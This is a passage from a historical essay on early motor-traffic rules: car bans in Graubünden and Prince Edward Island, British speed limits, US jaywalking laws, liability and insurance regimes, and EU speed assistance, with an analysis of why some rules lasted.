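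| National limit of 20 mph, Britain | 1903–1930 | Parliament | Parliament abolished it for cars | No |
| Limit of 30 mph in built-up areas, Britain | 1934 Act | Ministers and pedestrian campaigners | Still in force; Wales now uses 20 mph | Yes |
| Compulsory speed governors, Cincinnati | 1923 | A small committee and its petitioners | Voters rejected them; new European cars have a milder device | Never adopted |
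| Fines for crossing mid-block, United States | From about 1912 | Councils, police and motor clubs | Common for a century; several places have loosened them since 2021 | Yes, but weakening |
| Pedestrians' duty to yield outside crosswalks, United States | 1926 model code | Motor clubs, officials and insurers | Still the usual rule | Yes |
| Compulsory insurance | Massachusetts 1927, Britain 1930 | Legislators worried about unpaid victims | Still in force, and now almost universal | Yes |
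| Strict liability | Germany 1909, Netherlands 1924, France 1930 | Legislators and, in France, judges | Still in force, and now kinder to pedestrians | Yes |
| State limits on city speed rules, United States | 1926 model code | Motor clubs and the Commerce Department | Still common, with more exceptions | Yes |

The exact date a dispute ended is often unclear, but it makes little difference to these results. All the rules that failed the test were reversed within about thirty years of adoption, while those that passed still apply in most of the places that adopted them.

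### Graubünden votes on the car

In August 1900, the government of Graubünden, a large, thinly populated canton in the Swiss Alps, banned cars from every road. The official explanation, quoted in Rosenfluh's *Als die Autos skifahren lernten* (2018), was that foreign motorists had endangered and annoyed other travellers in the Engadine valley.

In 1906 the cantonal parliament drafted a law to open some roads. Opponents forced a popular vote, and on 13 October 1907 the all-male electorate firmly upheld the total ban (Landwehr 2024, *Graubünden*). The government could still grant individual permits, including one for a lorry that carried grain from Italy to a mill at Promontogno. Its driver had to pull over and switch off the engine whenever he met a cart, according to the Institut für Kulturforschung Graubünden's *Eines der ersten Bündner Autos*. A law of 5 March 1911 took away the government's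 power to issue permits, and the lorry's owner sold it the following year.

People had practical reasons to support the ban. Local communities maintained most of the roads, which were made of crushed stone, gravel and sand, and the first motorists were mainly rich visitors. Farmers did not want to pay for roads used by tourists whose cars left farmers covered in dust, hauliers feared for their livelihoods, and the canton had put a lot of money into the Rhaetian Railway, according to Swissinfo's *The Swiss canton where cars had to be pulled by horses*. Opponents of cars asked in one leaflet, "Who is the road for? For us or for foreign motorists?" Many resorts also supported the ban at first because they thought guests from Berlin or London came to escape traffic.

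The First World War weakened the case for the ban. The army took horses, so moving goods became much more expensive, and lorries had to supply the valleys. Doctors wanted cars to reach remote patients. In June 1919 the Post Bus began running between Reichenau and Flims, cutting the journey by two hours and fifty minutes. The canton could not stop it because the postal service was federal. For many residents, the bus was their first contact with a motor vehicle, according to Zwischengas' *Das Jahrhundert des Automobils*, a report on an exhibition by the historian Simon Bundi.

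Graubünden's voters changed their minds slowly and not always in the same direction. On 13 March 1921 they approved exceptions for doctors, fire brigades and some other occupations, according to Swiss Spectator's *Graubünden Car Free 1900-1925*. Ten weeks later Switzerland voted on whether to give the federal government power over car and bicycle traffic. The measure won 59.8 per cent of the vote nationally but only 27.6 per cent in Graubünden, according to the Swiss Federal Statistical Office's *Arrêté fédéral concernant l'insertion dans la constitution fédérale d'un art. 37bis*. Some of the canton's no voters were probably rejecting federal power as much as cars. The Documentation Library St. Moritz's *Petrol* describes how opponents of the car played on mistrust of "foreign, dictatorial influences" from the capital.

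In June 1923 the canton's voters agreed to open some roads on trial until the end of 1924. After another vote on 18 January 1925, the 1911 ban came back in full. Motorists could not drive across a cantonal road, according to a government notice in the Zwischengas press archive. On 21 June 1925, 52 per cent voted to let cars in.

Accounts differ on the number of votes. Swissinfo counts ten, while others count seven or nine, perhaps because they leave out some of the votes on partial changes. Voters approved exceptions in 1921 and the trial in 1923, so Swissinfo cannot be right that they refused to relax the ban in the first nine votes.

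People also said that the authorities had chosen a June date because farmers, who mostly opposed cars, would be up in the mountains with their cattle. Steiner (2025), in *Graubünden’s hairpin turn from car-free to four-wheel drive*, thinks the suspicion had some basis. About 17,000 men in the canton cast valid votes in the federal ballots of 1921 and 1927. If a similar number voted in June 1925, the majority was only about 700, so a few hundred absent farmers could have changed the result. The January vote, held when the cattle were in their stalls, had gone against cars. But the trial had also ended shortly before the June vote, and some voters may have missed the cars once the ban returned.

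Even under the new law, large coaches stayed banned until 1927, and the canton kept vans and lorries out of valleys that the railway served. The speed limit for cars in towns and villages was 12 kilometres an hour. Some people scattered nails on the roads. Even so, the number of vehicles grew tenfold within six years, and hotels and garages soon depended on motorists. In 1927, 53.2 per cent of Graubünden's voters supported a federal traffic law that the country as a whole rejected, according to the office's *Bundesgesetz über den Automobil- und Fahrradverkehr, Abstimmung vom 15.05.1927*. The question differed from the one in 1921, but the result suggests that much of the old resistance had gone.

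### Seven cars on Prince Edward Island

Prince Edward Island, a small farming province in eastern Canada, had seven cars when its legislature unanimously banned them in March 1908. Anyone caught driving faced a $500 fine or six months in jail. Farmers complained that cars frightened their horses and kept them from taking goods to market.

In 1913 businessmen who wanted more tourists persuaded the legislature to allow cars on Mondays, Wednesdays and Thursdays. The other days were kept free of cars for markets, shopping and church. Farmers were furious that nobody had consulted them, so the government let each school district vote. By estimates made at the time, more than 90 per cent of voters wanted the full ban back, but the government suppressed the official results.

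The island then had a patchwork of open and closed roads. Some owners hired horses to tow their cars through closed districts. Frank Tuplin, a rich fox breeder, sent his car by train from Summerside to Charlottetown, drove it around for the day and sent it back the same way. Later, a district could open its roads if 75 per cent of its residents signed a petition. In 1917 the legislature split 14–14 on a bill to end the ban everywhere, and the Speaker broke the tie in favour of the bill. The last restrictions ended in 1919.

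Stewart (1978), in *The Island Meets the Auto*, asked whether Prince Edward Island's ban was ludicrous or "a natural, even logical response" to local conditions. It was fairly logical in 1908, when almost everyone travelled by horse and the ban inconvenienced only a handful of motorists. *Regulating the Automobile in Ontario* (2014) argues that early car rules in that nearby province came from wider social conflicts, not a stubborn hatred of technology. Graubünden and Prince Edward Island fit that description, since most of the people demanding bans were farmers and most drivers were rich. As the island's economy improved and cars became cheaper, more farmers could imagine owning one, and the ban began to restrict them too.

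### Britain drops its speed limit and brings one back

Britain allowed cars but from 1903 limited them to 20 miles an hour. Police hid beside roads with stopwatches, and in 1905 motorists founded the Automobile Association, partly to warn each other about speed traps. By the late 1920s, so many drivers ignored the limit that even many people who worried about safety thought it undermined respect for the law. The Road Traffic Act 1930 abolished the speed limit for private cars and made insurance compulsory.

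Road deaths fell from 7,305 in 1930 to 6,691 in 1931, the first year without the limit, but rose to 7,343 by 1934. About half of the dead were pedestrians. In 1934 Parliament passed a second Road Traffic Act, which set a limit of 30 miles an hour in built-up areas, usually meaning streets with regular lamp-posts. It took effect in March 1935, and deaths that year fell to 6,502. The limit probably helped, but the fall can't all be attributed to it, because the government was also introducing driving tests and marked pedestrian crossings.

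Parliament restored a speed limit while car ownership was growing, but set it higher than the old 20 miles an hour and applied it only where people lived and walked. Drivers could obey it and still cross the country in reasonable time, which was much harder when they had to keep to 20 on empty roads. The rule has lasted more than ninety years. In September 2023 Wales lowered its usual limit on such streets to 20, and nearly 470,000 people signed a petition against the change, though hardly anyone argued for having no limit.

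Switzerland took longer to make the same reversal. It abolished its general speed limits in 1932, when a federal traffic law finally passed, and did not restore a limit in towns until 1959. That limit was 60 kilometres an hour, and the government lowered it to 50 in 1984.

### Jaywalking laws begin to loosen

American rules that fined pedestrians for crossing mid-block lasted much longer than the early speed limits, although pedestrians never obeyed them very well. The recent challenge to these rules has come mainly from people concerned about policing. In September 2020, sheriff's deputies in San Clemente, California, stopped Kurt Reinhold, a homeless Black man, on suspicion of jaywalking, and one of them shot him dead in the struggle that followed.

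In March 2021, Virginia became the first state to bar police from stopping pedestrians just for jaywalking. Two months later, Kansas City, Missouri, where police had begun serious enforcement in 1912, repealed its jaywalking ordinance. Local campaigners had found that Black residents, about 30 per cent of the city's population, received about 65 per cent of its jaywalking tickets over three years.

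In 2021 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill to legalise most jaywalking, but he signed a narrower one the following year. Since January 2023, officers there have been able to stop a pedestrian for crossing illegally only if a reasonably careful person would see an immediate danger of a collision. Phil Ting, who sponsored the law, cited state data showing that Black Californians were up to four and a half times as likely as white ones to be stopped for jaywalking.

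The figures were starker in New York City, where police issued 467 jaywalking tickets in 2023. Black and Latino people, who make up about half of the population, received 92 per cent of them, so their rate per person was more than ten times everyone else's. These numbers do not show who crossed illegally, and part of the gap may come from where police patrol, but nobody has offered a good reason to think that Black and Latino New Yorkers jaywalk ten times as often.

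The New York council legalised crossing mid-block and against the signal in September 2024, and the change took effect in February 2025. The city's transport department had warned that about 200 people had died in such crossings over five years, roughly a third of all pedestrian deaths. The deaths were a good reason to worry about the crossings but a weak argument for the tickets, which were so rare that they can hardly have deterred many people. If each of the city's roughly eight million residents jaywalked once a week, 467 tickets a year would mean a chance of about one in 900,000 of getting a ticket for any one crossing.

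It is unclear from pedestrian deaths whether the reforms made streets safer or more dangerous. In Virginia, deaths rose from 125 in 2021 to 171 in 2022, then fell to 133 in 2023. In California, they fell from 1,208 in 2022 to 1,106 in 2023, the first year of the new law. That was a drop of about 8 per cent, compared with about 4 per cent nationally. Drivers' speeds, bigger vehicles and changes in how much people walked could all have affected these totals, and a single year is weak evidence. California's law requires the Highway Patrol to report on its effects by January 2028. A useful study would compare mid-block and crosswalk injuries before and after the change, both in states that changed their rules and in states that kept their old ones.

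These reforms are weakening the fines, but none has restored the equal rights of 1910, and drivers still have priority between corners. New York's pedestrians may now cross where they like, but they must yield to cars outside a crosswalk, which is almost exactly what the 1926 model code proposed.

Jaywalking can also still leave an injured pedestrian without compensation. Virginia, Alabama, Maryland and North Carolina are the only states that generally keep the old rule of contributory negligence. A Virginia police officer cannot stop a woman just for crossing mid-block, but if a car hits her there and a jury decides she was slightly careless, she may recover nothing.

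### The rules on paying for injuries

Most U.S. states have dropped contributory negligence, largely since the late 1960s, and Britain did so in 1945. Compulsory insurance has lasted, although it spread slowly in the United States. For almost thirty years after its law took effect in 1927, Massachusetts was the only state that required every motorist to have liability insurance. New York passed its law in 1956, and North Carolina followed in 1957. Today New Hampshire is the only state that lets most drivers go without insurance or an approved substitute.

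Massachusetts also adopted part of the idea behind the Columbia compensation plan. In 1970 it became the first state to pass a law under which drivers' own insurers paid smaller injury claims regardless of who was at fault. About a dozen states now have a version of this rule, though others tried it and returned to a fault-based system.

Europe's strict liability rules have survived too, and legislators and judges have made them more generous to pedestrians. Since 2002, a German car's keeper can no longer avoid compensating an injured pedestrian by proving that the accident was unavoidable, and a child under ten generally does not lose compensation for being careless in traffic. A French law of 1985 lets injured pedestrians receive full compensation unless their own inexcusable fault was the only cause of the accident, and it protects children and people over seventy even more strongly. Dutch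 courts decided in the early 1990s that motorists must generally compensate injured children under fourteen in full and older pedestrians for at least half of their losses.

### Speed limiters return

Cincinnati's voters rejected speed governors in 1923, but European rules have required speed limiters on heavy lorries since the 1990s, usually set to 90 kilometres an hour. The European Union has also required "intelligent speed assistance" in new car models since July 2022 and in every new car sold since July 2024.

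The system uses a camera, a digital map or both to work out the local speed limit. If the driver goes too fast, it can sound a warning, vibrate, push back against the accelerator pedal or reduce engine power. The driver can override the system by pressing the accelerator harder, or switch it off, but it comes back on the next time the car starts.

This device avoids most of the objections that Cincinnati's opponents raised. It adjusts to the road, so drivers are not held to city speeds on country highways. Manufacturers fit it to new cars in all the member countries, so visitors do not need to buy one to enter a city. It is also much weaker, since drivers can turn off the warnings every day. European legislators adopted it as a technical standard for new cars and did not ask voters to change the cars they already owned.

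American politicians have been more cautious. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required new cars in the state to warn drivers who went more than ten miles an hour over the limit. Since July 2026, Virginia judges have been able to order actual speed limiters, but only for the small number of drivers convicted of certain kinds of extreme speeding.

### Why some rules were hard to undo

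Economists and political scientists call it path dependence when an early choice makes alternatives harder to adopt later, so that the choice persists even if the original reasons for it have gone. Rebuilt streets are the clearest example. Someone who lives ten miles from work needs an hour to get there at ten miles an hour but only twenty minutes at thirty. In 1910 few people lived that far from their jobs. Once millions had bought houses in suburbs built around the car, a return to the old speed limits would have added hours to their weekly commutes. Something similar happened in Graubünden after 1934, when federal money for mountain roads helped it build the network that its tourist industry now relies on.

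Uniform codes also slowed change because, after states adopted the model traffic code or similar laws, a city that wanted lower speed limits often had to ask the legislature. New York City needed a state law to lower its default limit from 30 miles an hour to 25 in 2014, and another in 2024 before it could lower the limit to 20 on most streets. Campaigners named the second law after Sammy Cohen Eckstein, a twelve-year-old whom a van driver killed in Brooklyn in 2013. His mother and other bereaved parents went on hunger strike for it in 2023.

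Insurance helped other rules last by making them cheap for each motorist. Drivers would have had a strong reason to fight strict liability if they had to pay whole hospital bills themselves, but they pay yearly premiums instead and may not even know which liability rule those reflect. Insurers had opposed compulsory cover in Massachusetts, but once they had customers, price tables and claims offices, they had much less to gain from abolishing it. Their interest does not explain everything, since Massachusetts kept its law for decades while insurers elsewhere went on opposing similar ones.

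Organised supporters mattered most when a rule was under attack. Graubünden's hauliers and railway helped defend its ban, and after 1925 the railway still had enough influence to keep lorries out of some valleys. But the ban hurt hotel owners, doctors and shopkeepers more each year, and they could organise too. Motor clubs kept defending drivers' priority on American streets, while pedestrians, who were almost everybody, seldom thought of themselves as a group.

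Habit is a less convincing explanation for why jaywalking laws lasted. Children did learn to cross at corners, but adults in New York kept crossing wherever they could. The fines probably survived because police seldom issued them, so most people had no reason to demand a repeal. Those who did get tickets were often poor and had little influence over the council. Graubünden's ban on cars could not survive this way, because it affected every motorist who reached the border, where they had to find a horse.

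### Would mass car ownership have produced the same rules anyway?

A sceptic could say that once most families had a car, they were bound to vote for rules that suited drivers, whatever motor clubs or protesters had done in the 1920s.

This explains the fate of the bans and the very low speed limits quite well. No rich country with widespread car ownership has kept either across its whole road network. On Prince Edward Island, too, opposition faded as cars became affordable. The explanation fits Graubünden less well. At the end of 1925 it had 136 registered passenger cars, or about one for every 900 people, so almost none of the men who voted to lift the ban can have owned one. They were responding to the Post Bus, expensive horses and the fear of losing tourists. Car ownership still mattered, but mostly in the places the tourists came from.

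The argument that car ownership determines the rules explains liability much less well. Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands all now have roughly one car for every two people. In Britain, a pedestrian hit by an ordinary car still has to prove that the driver was careless. In the other three countries the pedestrian usually does not, and the law there has become more favourable to pedestrians as more voters have bought cars. If the argument were right, the four countries' liability rules should have become more alike, or at least more favourable to drivers.

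Legal tradition explains part of the difference. French judges, for example, could rely on an article of the Civil Code that English judges did not have. The comparison therefore shows that countries with mass car ownership could still have different rules, but it does not show that early protest produced the more generous ones.

Pedestrian rules also varied. Britain never adopted a general jaywalking law. After about 3,300 people, more than 400 of them children, died on Dutch roads in 1971, parents and other campaigners blocked streets under the slogan "Stop the child murder". Although car ownership was rising fast, the Dutch government went further than Britain in 1976 by giving legal status to the *woonerf*, a residential street where people may walk and children may play across the full width of the road, and drivers must go at walking pace.
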